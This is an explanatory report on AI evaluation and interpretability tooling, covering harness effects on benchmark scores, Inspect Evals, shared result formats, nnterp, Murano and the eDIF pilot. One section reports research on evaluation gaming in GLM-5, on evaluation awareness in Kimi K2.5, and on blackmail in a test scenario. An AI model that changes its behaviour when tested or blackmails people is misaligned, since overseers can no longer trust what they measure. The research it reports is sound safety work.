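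Inspect's standard vLLM provider is fast and supports tools, but the guide lists no option for returning activations. vLLM-Lens adds access to activations and steering to this provider and otherwise works the same way.

### Only the residual stream

For now, vLLM-Lens can read and change only the residual stream. The experiment from the first section, which inverted an answer by changing three MLP neurons, would need an additional hook, as would a study of attention patterns. The developers say coding agents can add such hooks fairly easily. They recommend nnsight or TransformerLens to researchers who need more flexibility.

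Activation patching on the residual stream is still possible in principle, with a small change of method. Instead of replacing the corrupted activation, the researcher saves it along with the clean one and steers with the difference:

$$\text{corrupted} + (\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}) = \text{clean}$$

This can locate the layer and token where a piece of information matters. But the residual stream is a sum, so it can't show which attention head or MLP contributed the information. Serving engines also don't normally calculate gradients, which attribution patching needs.

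Other tools for vLLM expose more of the model's internals. interp-engine has 34 standard hook points, and *vLLM.hook*, another plug-in, can analyse attention patterns and individual heads. All these tools read activations from vLLM's own version of the model, which may differ from the one in Transformers. A researcher who trained a probe with Transformers should therefore compare the two sets of activations on a few prompts before using the probe on a serving engine. Lin reports that interp-engine's developers checked its outputs for more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability tools, and found several errors in the other tools.

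## What shared formats make comparable and what they do not

Suppose one laboratory reports that its model scored 70% on the geography test, and another reports 80% for a different model. We can conclude that the second model knows more geography only if both laboratories used the same task, meaning the same questions and the same criteria for a right answer, and the same harness, or harnesses that treat the two models alike. Others can check these conditions only if both laboratories recorded how they got their results. Researchers can standardise the task, the harness or the record without standardising the other two.

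### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games it keeps private. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

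The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to compact long conversations.

The headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, "max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. The full results separate the two effects:

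| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same reasoning effort, Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness, by 36 points at "max" and 80 at "low". Its score depended heavily on effort with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, so someone who used only one harness would reach a different conclusion about whether effort matters than someone who used only the other. The higher-scoring runs also cost less. At "max", the run cost $17,332 with the Provider Adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness.

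OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

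OpenAI has an interest in this result because the post recommends OpenAI's programming interface. But a later test of Astra, which ARC Prize ran itself, also supports the result.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly distort the gap between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the improvement was still large, but 55 points instead of 92.

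ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is the better test. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every model, and expects a truly general AI to manage with it. OpenAI replies that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that customers use them that way. A common harness can therefore put some models at a disadvantage. But if each model runs with its own company's features, the score measures the model and the software together. ARC Prize now reports both results with separate labels, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

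Inspect doesn't remove this problem, because it lets researchers choose whether to send reasoning back to the model and whether to compact the conversation. Two people can run the same agent task in Inspect with different settings and reproduce much the same difference.

### Three versions of one exam

A harness can change scores even when the model only has to pick a letter. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three implementations of the exam. The ranking used the LM Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Meta had adapted the code of MMLU's creators, and Stanford's HELM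 project had its own version.

All three implementations gave the model nearly the same prompt but scored its answer differently. Suppose the right option is B, and the model's most likely next tokens are "The" at 40%, "B" at 25% and "A" at 15%. The original code compared only the probabilities of the four letters, so it would have marked the model correct. HELM took the most likely token overall, "The", so it would have marked the model wrong. The LM Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, such as "B. It created anger at the United States", so the wording and length of each option affected the result.

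Hugging Face ran all three on the same models:

| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The original code and HELM give nearly the same scores, probably because every prompt started with five solved examples, which show the model that it should reply with a letter. With the LM Evaluation Harness, LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower than with the other two implementations. GPT-NeoX scored 7 points higher, after scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing with the original code and HELM. Because the error varied by model, it also changed the ranking, moving Falcon 40B from third place to first.

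Some differences between harnesses have little effect on scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares several libraries' code for GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. The libraries word their prompts differently, and the default temperature is 0.5 in some and 1.0 in another, but the scores that AI companies report still match those from independent runs. It is hard to know in advance which details matter, so it is safest to use the same code.

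### How Inspect Evals checks its implementations

Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, so a researcher who wants an MMLU score doesn't have to write another version of the benchmark. UK AISI advertises implementations of over 200 popular benchmarks. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* lists more than 120 implementations containing over 200 Inspect tasks, so the higher figure may partly come from counting several tasks for the same benchmark.

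Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how they checked new contributions when the collection had about 70 evaluations. Volunteers tested each other's code, and someone read the logs to make sure a strong model or a person could complete the samples. They then ran leading models and compared the scores with the reference implementation's, usually the one from the original paper. Any difference of more than 5% had to be investigated. These differences were fairly common because papers often leave out details such as the temperature.

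Running a whole benchmark can be expensive, so contributors often tested a random 10 to 20% of the data, or as much as $100 would buy. Testing fewer questions makes the comparison with the published score less precise. If the published score is 70% and a contributor tests 100 questions, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. If the limit of 5% means 5 percentage points, a perfect implementation would fall outside it by chance more than a quarter of the time. An implementation with a fault that lowers scores by 5 points would pass nearly half the time.

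Agent evaluations are even harder to check because they have few tasks and a model may fail all of them. Two implementations can then both score 0% even if one has a broken tool. Abbas and colleagues therefore had contributors read the logs of failed runs to look for problems they could fix.

The current rules are looser. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still tells people who change an existing evaluation to compare its results with those of a reference implementation, if one is available, and to document any discrepancies. But the project no longer enforces its older code quality checklist, which contributors can now use to review their own work.

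### The register

As the collection grew, different evaluations began to need incompatible versions of the same software, and checking every submission thoroughly took too long. Since 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals has not accepted code for new evaluations. Authors keep the code in their own repositories and add a short file to a register. The file points to one exact version of the code, called a commit. Users download that commit and install it separately, so updating one evaluation can't break another.

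The Inspect Evals guide to the register lists the checks for a new entry. A program confirms that the repository is public, that the commit exists and that the evaluation's name is not already in use. Claude then reviews the code to check that each task has a dataset and a scorer, that the description matches what the code does, and that the code doesn't steal passwords or run a model's commands outside a sandbox. Maintainers can overrule Claude's objections.

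None of these checks compares the evaluation's scores with published ones. An author can add a report of results, with the commit that produced them, but doesn't have to follow the project's guidelines on validity and scoring. A researcher can therefore use the register to find the code and which version to run, but she still has to judge whether the evaluation measures what it is supposed to.

To report a mistake in an evaluation, people open an issue and upload Inspect logs that show the problem, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). The logs let the maintainers see whether the model gave a wrong answer or the scorer rejected a right one, without paying to repeat the run. Only contributors the maintainers have approved in advance can submit a correction to the code.

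### Version numbers for tasks

Correcting a task can change its scores, so tasks need version numbers, as models do. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* guide defines a version as a number followed by a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect results, for example a new prompt, a different dataset or a repaired scorer. The letter changes when users have to call the task differently, for example because an option was renamed.

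MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, went from version 3-A to 4-B on 26 February 2026. The new version raised the time limit per sample to six minutes. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses this case to show how an update can make comparisons misleading. If a researcher tests GPT-4o, upgrades the package and then gets a better result with GPT-5, the extra time may explain part of the improvement.

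She can rerun GPT-4o on the new version, or install the old version and run GPT-5 on it. Both cost money, and the first requires rerunning every older model in the comparison. In the guide's made-up scores, GPT-4o rises from 0.909 to 0.920 on the new version, and GPT-5 gets 0.955. The update would account for about a quarter of the original gap, but the standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06 are too large to be sure of any of these differences.

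Inspect records a task's version number in the log as `task_version`. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* states that two logs with the same number have comparable results, but this is true only if the rest of the set-up matches. A researcher can replace a task's solver or lower its token limit from the command line without changing the version number, so she also has to compare the other settings in the two logs.

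### A common record of results

Inspect logs work well for people who use Inspect, but HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness save their results in other formats, and many scores exist only in a paper or on a website. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched a common format in February 2026. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe a file with five blocks of information. For a run of the geography test, they might contain:

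| Block | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, and whether the result comes from a run or a publication | An independent group's own run |
| Model | The model's name and the service or engine that ran it | Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM |
| Generation settings | Temperature, number of samples and similar choices | Temperature 0 |
| Results | Each score, its uncertainty and what the scale means | Accuracy 0.70, standard error 0.032 |
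| Samples (optional) | The prompt, reply and score for each question | 200 lines |

The file's description of the scale includes whether lower scores are better, which helps readers interpret a result correctly. For example, a score of 0.31 is good if it measures how often a model is offensive, but poor if it measures how often the model's programs work. Researchers can use the samples to compare two models question by question.

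Programs convert logs from Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness into this format. By 4 May 2026, the public collection held more than 200,000 results. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can also display a score on the model's Hugging Face page, with a link to the full record.

Batzner and colleagues chose to accept incomplete records because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results. If a paper doesn't give the temperature, for example, the file leaves it out. They also gave each run its own identifier rather than treating two runs as the same evaluation whenever a fixed list of settings matches. Later researchers can decide which runs belong together.

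The shared format makes differences easier to find but doesn't resolve them. The collection keeps both of LLaMA 65B's old MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, as valid records with their sources. Readers can see from the rest of each record that the scores come from different harnesses. If the records didn't name the harnesses, the format could not supply that information.

### When the task itself is wrong

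A faulty task stays faulty even with a perfect harness and a complete record. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems for a model to fix, and hidden tests check each repair, much like `check.py` in the coding task described earlier. Such tests can be too narrow. If `check.py` also required the repaired function to call a helper named `is_leap`, which wasn't in the instructions, it would reject a correct repair that used Python's date library.

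In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The share is probably lower among the other 362 problems, because OpenAI selected the 138 for frequent failures. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise scores, while the flawed tests lower them. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

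Mistakes in these tests affect every harness that loads them. Checking an implementation against published results doesn't reveal these mistakes, because the implementation passes if it reproduces the reference scores, even when those scores count correct repairs as failures. To find the mistakes, someone has to read the failed attempts and check whether they were really wrong.

### Common names for a model's parts

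Similarly, in white-box experiments, two researchers can both report a result for "the output of layer 5" but have read different activations. The nnsight add-on nnterp reduces this risk by giving the parts of every supported model the same names. For example, a researcher writes `model.layers_output[5]` whether the model is GPT-2, Llama or Gemma. Hugging Face's own code still runs the model.

Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, explains that this expression always returns the residual stream as a plain tensor, even if the model wraps it in a tuple. When nnterp loads a model, it also runs four tests:

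- The outputs of the modules have the expected shapes.
- The attention weights for each token add up to 1.
- An intervention changes the model's output.
- Skipping a layer affects only what comes after it.

These tests catch a wrongly named module or an intervention that does nothing. Dumas calls them sanity checks, not proof that everything is correct. Attention weights are the most fragile part, because nnterp reads them with nnsight's source tracing and so depends on names inside Hugging Face's code. The weights are also available only with a slower method of calculating attention.

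Shared names make results only partly comparable. A library can process a model's weights in a way that changes the residual stream but not the output (see the section on TransformerLens), so two studies can use the same name for different numbers.

### Whole experiments as pipelines

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, August 2026), a paper from the Technical University of Darmstadt and other institutions, describes an attempt to standardise the experiment as well as the names. Murano represents a study as a pipeline, an ordered list of steps that can load prompts, record activations, estimate which parts of the model matter, intervene and measure the effect. Each step declares which results it needs and which it produces, so a researcher can check before starting a long run that earlier steps supply everything the later ones need.

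Steps refer to parts of the model by standard addresses. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query vector of attention head 3 in layer 5, at the last token of the prompt. (A head compares query vectors with key vectors to decide which tokens to attend to.) A step that finds important heads can pass their addresses to a step that switches them off.

To test the system, Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated parts of two published studies. The first, a 2023 study, examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences about one person giving something to another. In one prompt, Mary and John go shopping and John hands over a drink, and the model has to name the recipient, "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who ran the 2023 study, identified three "name mover" heads that promote this answer and two that work against it.

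Murano's version replaced the output of each of the model's 144 heads, one at a time, with that head's output on a corrupted prompt. It found the same five heads. The three largest drops in the score came from replacing the three name movers, and the two largest increases came from replacing the other two heads.

The evidence was weaker for a more detailed claim in the original study, that another group of heads steers the name movers through their queries. In Murano's test, patching this route reduced the logit difference for two of the three name movers, by 29% and 23% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts. For the third, it rose by 5%. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.48 to 3.52. The model may have other heads that can take over, like the either-or components in the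 first section.

The second study was Marks and Tegmark's work on how Llama 2 represents truth. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Murano subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and used the resulting vector for steering. The effect is the share of the original gap between true and false statements that steering covers:

| Test | Original study | Murano |
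|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Subtracting it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These results are very close. Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared the accuracy of probes across 24 combinations of training data, test data and method, and the largest difference was 10.5 percentage points. The pipeline reproduced the effect of steering much more closely than the accuracy of some probes.

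Both reproductions used one fixed set of prompts and settings, so they can't show whether the remaining differences come from chance, from small choices in the code or from a weakness in the original findings. With a saved pipeline, another researcher could investigate this by changing one step at a time, but would still need the same data and software versions. The versions matter because Murano runs on nnterp, which runs on nnsight, which runs Hugging Face's code, and a mistake in any of these can affect every Murano experiment that depends on it.

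### Whether shared tools spread errors

Abbas and colleagues raise an objection to their own project: if an implementation in a central collection has a mistake, everyone who uses it gets the same wrong result. Teams that write their own code make different mistakes, and the disagreement between their scores is a warning that is lost when they all use the same code. Their agreement may then look like confirmation.

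The usual reply is that a shared tool has more people looking for mistakes, and that one correction reaches every user. The MMLU case supports both sides. Hugging Face's ranking relied on one harness, so the unusual scoring method affected every model in the ranking. After the investigation, contributors changed the harness to match the original MMLU code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. Hugging Face described the problem as a difference between implementations, not a bug, but the correction changed the published scores.

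However, users noticed the problem only because Meta's paper had used different code. If Meta had also used the LM Evaluation Harness, both sources would have reported a score of about 49% for LLaMA 65B.

In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models started to return a tensor instead of a tuple. As a result, old intervention code may change only the first prompt in a batch. According to Dumas, this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and nnterp's tests caught the change on the first day. Dumas doesn't identify any published result that it altered, so the extent of the damage is unknown. The fault came from a library that nearly everyone shares, but another shared library caught it, and researchers with only private code would have missed the warning.

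A correction also doesn't change scores that papers have already published. Researchers who keep an old version to make their results comparable keep its mistakes too, and an entry in the Inspect Evals register points to the faulty commit until somebody updates it. Version numbers at least show which results came before the correction.

On this evidence, shared code is better than ten private versions, provided that somebody maintains an independent version to compare it with. A researcher can make the comparison with little work by saving a model's replies to 100 questions, grading them with both the shared scorer and the independent one, and checking each question on which the grades differ. Because both scorers grade the same replies, the model's randomness can't explain a difference. If a fault affects five questions, she can find it by reading those five replies, whereas sampling error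 would hide it if she compared averages from two separate runs.

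## What the tools save researchers and who keeps them running

A shared service such as NDIF is most useful if researchers want to study large models but can't run them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked for signs of this in 184 papers from a 2024 survey of interpretability research. For each paper, they noted the largest open-weight model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%.

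Stronger models existed for nearly all of that period. Meta released LLaMA 65B, which scores about 64%, to researchers in February 2023. A small group of papers studied models that score 70% or more. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and hardware constraints may partly explain why the other papers studied weaker models.

### Other reasons to study small models

Some papers from early 2023 probably describe work that began before the better models came out. Others address questions that are easier to answer in a small model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and a researcher can test them all within minutes, whereas Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128. A study of GPT-2 can also build on years of earlier results, such as the discovery of name mover heads. Until 2026, TransformerLens worked best with models that resembled GPT-2, so some researchers may have chosen a model to suit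 the tool.

An MMLU score is also a rough measure of researchers' access to hardware. GPT-NeoX 20B scored only 26% in Hugging Face's comparison of harnesses, but its weights take up 40 GB. A paper on that model counts as a study of a weak model, even though the researchers needed a large GPU to run it. When a model had no recorded score, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated one from its nearest neighbours.

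The 40% threshold is also dated. Google reports about 51% for Gemma 2 2B, which needs only about 5 GB. If someone repeated the count today, fewer papers would fall below 40%, even if researchers still used only models that fit on a laptop.

Recent papers still study small models. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that now includes work from 2026, lists one study of how Pythia-1.4B learns to associate tokens and another that looks for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task, in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. These examples are not a new count, and there are counterexamples, such as Goodfire's work on a trillion-parameter model.

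### Behaviour in very large models

Working on small models is a problem only if large ones behave differently. Read and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for evaluation gaming, in which a model changes its behaviour because it recognises that it is being tested. They found signs of it in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, but not in smaller models.

They also found that Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, sometimes wrote that it might be in a test. This is called evaluation awareness, and it doesn't necessarily lead a model to game the test. In a scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail someone, Kimi K2.5 did so about as often whether or not it mentioned a test.

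Size may not be the cause, because these models also differ from the smaller ones in training data, training methods and release date. The wording of the test matters too. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed various open-weight models on similar scenarios, and most almost never mentioned being tested. Whether a model did depended on how plausible the task was. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated the awareness even in capable models.

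To understand evaluation gaming in GLM-5, a researcher has to study GLM-5 itself, and reading its answers isn't enough because a model could recognise a test without writing so. Researchers can use probes and steering to look for this hidden awareness, but both methods need access to the model's internals. UK AISI notes that some of its Model Transparency team's research requires the weights. In June 2026, NDIF's home page listed neither GLM-5 nor Kimi K2.5, so an outside group would have had to ask NDIF to load them or find its own machines.

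### A European copy of NDIF

If researchers use small models because they lack access to larger ones, they should switch when someone offers that access. A pilot in Germany, described in *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025), provides a small test of this. From 12 May to 25 June 2025, a team at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences ran a copy of NDIF called eDIF, the European Deep Inference Fabric, as part of a master's programme.

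The team advertised by email and on Discord, a chat service, and received 29 applications. It chose 16 researchers from seven European countries, based on their expertise in interpretability, their need for a lot of computation and whether the server could run their experiments. They got free access, tutorials and a chance to comment halfway through.

The server had eight Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. The team divided them among three main models:

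| Model | GPUs | Their memory | Weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 48 GB | 0.25 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 96 GB | 16 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 5 | 240 GB | 141 GB |

The last two are Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger R1 model. At 16 bits, the weights of all three take up about 157 GB of the server's 384 GB. Running experiments uses some of the rest, but GPT-2 small must have left nearly all of its GPU's memory idle, because the software couldn't put two models on one GPU. The team also had no automatic way to work out how many GPUs a model needed, so it relied on estimates and trial and error.

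The server received few requests in mid-May but more than 700 on its busiest day in late June, or about one every two minutes if spread evenly. NDIF's developers simulated a much heavier load of 100 users within 30 seconds. The server processed most requests successfully, but models sometimes froze. Models split across several GPUs also crashed occasionally when an experiment accessed their weights or biases.

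Participants complained about slow downloads, which took up to 30 minutes. At 10 MB per second, a 30-minute download would transfer 18 GB, which holds the residual stream at every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model for about 69,000 tokens. Many applicants wanted to train sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large number of simpler features. This training can take many millions of tokens. Doing it on the server would be better, but eDIF had no built-in support for that. Participants also asked for compressed results, automatic retries after a lost connection, and a way to run several steps in one request.

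### Moving the service to a university cluster

The team also tried eDIF on a cluster at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen and Nuremberg. The cluster had eight AMD MI300X GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, or 1,536 GB in total. That is four times the memory of the Ansbach server and enough for Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the code ran on AMD's GPUs after small changes, because PyTorch hides most of the differences between AMD's and Nvidia's hardware.

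NDIF's server software runs in Docker, which needs administrator rights that shared clusters don't give their users. To run it on the cluster, the team had to move the core services to Apptainer, a container system for such clusters. Because Apptainer lacks some of Docker's features, they also had to rebuild parts of the set-up by hand.

The cluster also assigns GPUs to each job for a limited time, but a service like NDIF has to keep a model loaded while it waits for requests. The team hosted one more model, Llama 4 Maverick, at the university for tests, but ran out of time to deploy it fully.

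Europe has large public supercomputers, such as LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. The Erlangen test suggests that their hardware would not be the main obstacle to a European NDIF. But their managers would have to permanently reserve some machines for a service that is sometimes idle, which is hard to justify when other researchers are waiting for GPUs.

### What the participants reported

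About half of the respondents estimated that eDIF had saved them 10–30% of their time. Another 33% estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. They rated onboarding and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5 on average. All wanted to keep their access, and 83.3% had made eDIF part of their research to some extent.

Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. They don't state the number, but the percentages fit six people, with three, two and one in the time-savings groups and five of the six making up the 83.3%. If so, ten of the 16 researchers didn't respond, and the share of all participants who had made eDIF part of their research could be anywhere from 5/16 (31%) to 15/16 (94%).

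The time savings also rest on guesses about how long the work would have taken without eDIF. An experiment on GPT-2 small could run on a laptop instead, but many researchers have no other way to experiment on the 70-billion-parameter model, so a percentage saving for that work has no clear meaning.

The pilot had no comparison group either. The 13 unsuccessful applicants can't serve as one, because the team chose the participants partly for their expertise. A future pilot could randomly choose which qualified applicants get access to the service, give everyone the same patching task, and record how long it takes with and without the service.

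The participants' choice of models is more informative because it doesn't depend on their estimates. The team had picked these researchers because they needed computation. They could use a 70-billion-parameter model for free, but they did so only occasionally and mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model. This counts against the idea that lack of access alone keeps researchers on small models.

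It's weak evidence, though. The pilot lasted just over six weeks, and people who are learning a new tool usually start with a small model. The crashes may also have discouraged some of them from using the largest one. Participants requested both compact models, such as Qwen and Gemma 3, and even larger ones.

The pilot is evidence that a small university can run NDIF's software on one server for several weeks, and that some researchers will use it and want more. That is narrower than Heithoff and colleagues' conclusion that the framework has "substantial utility" for interpretability research across Europe. NDIF's developers in Boston advised the team, so a group without their help might find the software harder to run.

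### Evidence of wider use

More than 500 public code repositories depend on TransformerLens, according to a 2025 comment on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. They include repositories from Meta's researchers and from METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, three organisations that work on AI safety. The figure excludes private code but includes abandoned projects and course exercises. Callum McDougall commented on the same page that TransformerLens was invaluable in creating ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers. A course like that can produce many small repositories.

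The best evidence of Inspect's usefulness is that government institutes rely on it for their own work. UK AISI runs its evaluations in Inspect, and its US counterpart, CAISI, has used Inspect to search agent transcripts for cheating. UK AISI, Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute helped found Inspect Evals in 2024.

These examples show that people use the tools, but not how much time the tools save. Without TransformerLens, a project that imports it might have needed a few more lines of PyTorch or several more weeks of work. The speed tests in earlier sections measure computing time, which is often a small part of the time a study takes.

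### One maintainer at a time

TransformerLens has depended heavily on one person at a time. Bryce Meyer took over maintenance from Neel Nanda and then designed `TransformerBridge`, which runs Hugging Face's model code instead of rewriting it. The 2025 Manifund appeal sought $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months of work on the bridge and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have let Meyer manage the library for the rest of the year.

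That is $60 for each of the 500 dependent repositories, far less than it would cost any of them to replace the library. But users benefit whether or not they pay, so each has a reason to let others pay. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the first two months himself. He disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of 2025.

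In February 2026, Jonah Larson became the main maintainer of TransformerLens because Meyer needed to step back. The change went smoothly, partly by luck. Larson, a software engineer who had worked with Meyer at a previous company, had followed the work on version 3.0 since the summer of 2025 and contributed code since the autumn. Meyer helped him finish the release. If Meyer had stopped without a successor, nobody would have been in charge of the library halfway through its largest redesign, when it had two ways of loading models.

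The bridge makes the job smaller, but TransformerLens now has to keep up with changes in Hugging Face's code, which its maintainer doesn't control.

### Institutes, a nonprofit and a grant

Inspect has more secure support because UK AISI needs it for its own evaluations and shares the development with Meridian Labs. Maintaining it takes considerable work. The November 2026 release of Inspect Evals requires Inspect 0.3.285 or later. If the last number counts releases, Inspect has had about two a week since May 2024. Many of these releases keep up with changes in commercial models and agents, so without updates, Inspect would soon stop working with new ones. UK AISI's priorities come first, so a user with different needs may have to write an extension.

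A different organisation, Generality Labs, maintains the ready-made evaluations, according to its *Inspect Evals* (2026). Generality Labs is a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating the risks of advanced AI. The package's listing still names UK AISI as its author, so a user could easily report a problem to the wrong organisation.

Generality Labs accepts code only from approved contributors, so its staff don't have to review patches from strangers, which can take longer than writing the fix themselves. But a researcher who finds a faulty scorer and knows how to fix it now has to send logs and wait. She can fix her own copy in the meantime, although her scores will then differ from everyone else's until the maintainers make the same change.

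NDIF gets its machines from Delta and lists a team of nine: five professors who lead the project, three software engineers and an outreach manager. The engineers work on both a public service and a library that changes quickly.

NDIF's page about the project doesn't say when its grant from the US National Science Foundation ends. A student planning a three-year thesis around the service would need to ask NDIF. To keep running after the grant, NDIF will need a renewal, another funder or a host institution willing to pay.

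The tools would fail in different ways if their maintainers stopped work:

| Tool | Maintainers | What users would notice |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Larson and volunteers | Old experiments run with saved software versions, but new architectures are missing |
| Inspect | UK AISI and Meridian Labs | Tests of local models still run, but connections to commercial models gradually break |
| Inspect Evals | Generality Labs | Evaluations still run, but mistakes in them remain |
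| nnsight | NDIF's team | Local experiments run until a new version of PyTorch or Transformers breaks them |
| NDIF | NDIF's team | Remote experiments stop as soon as the servers do |

The code for all five is public, so someone else could take it over. NDIF is the hardest to replace because a successor would also need the GPUs. eDIF could provide some of them. The participating institutions agreed to keep its Ansbach server running for selected users, and the team was negotiating access to a cluster of H200s. However, eDIF's long-term funding was also unsettled in 2025.

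### The common dependence on Hugging Face

All of these projects rely to some extent on the company Hugging Face. TransformerLens and nnsight normally run language models with its Transformers library and download the weights from its website. eDIF also took all its models from that website. Inspect can run local models with the same library, and Inspect Evals requires at least three Hugging Face packages, including the one that loads datasets.

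In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

Nvidia says that Hugging Face will remain an open platform, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says developers won't have to use Nvidia's technology. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) leaves open whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products anyway. The sale could make the platform more financially secure. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and an analyst at S&P Global told Axios that the company probably needs "deeper pockets" to grow.

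Researchers depend on Hugging Face for both software and hosting. Its Transformers library is open source, so if Nvidia took it in an unwelcome direction, others could continue developing it from an earlier version. But they would then have to add support for every new model themselves, which became too much work for the maintainers of TransformerLens.

A gradual loss of support for other companies' hardware would be harder to notice. eDIF's move to AMD GPUs needed few changes to the model code. Nvidia competes with AMD, and if it tested Transformers less thoroughly on AMD's GPUs, a later move could take much longer. eDIF's move depended mostly on PyTorch, which isn't part of the sale.

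Hosting is harder to replace. Hugging Face stores the files, records who has accepted each model's licence, and provides the names that scripts use to find a model. If a company withdrew a model or Hugging Face changed its terms, a script that loads `meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B` would stop working for anyone without a saved copy.

Ordinary updates have already caused problems without a change of owner. Version 4.54 of Transformers, for example, caused problems for older intervention code. Most studies are more likely to be disrupted by an update like this than by a decision by Nvidia.

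A researcher can guard against both by recording the exact versions of the model and the software and keeping her own copies of the files. This is easy for evaluations. Generality Labs recommends 100 GB of free disk space for Inspect Evals, and describes how to download the datasets on one computer and copy them to another that has no internet connection. A copy of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model again would require a machine like NDIF's.
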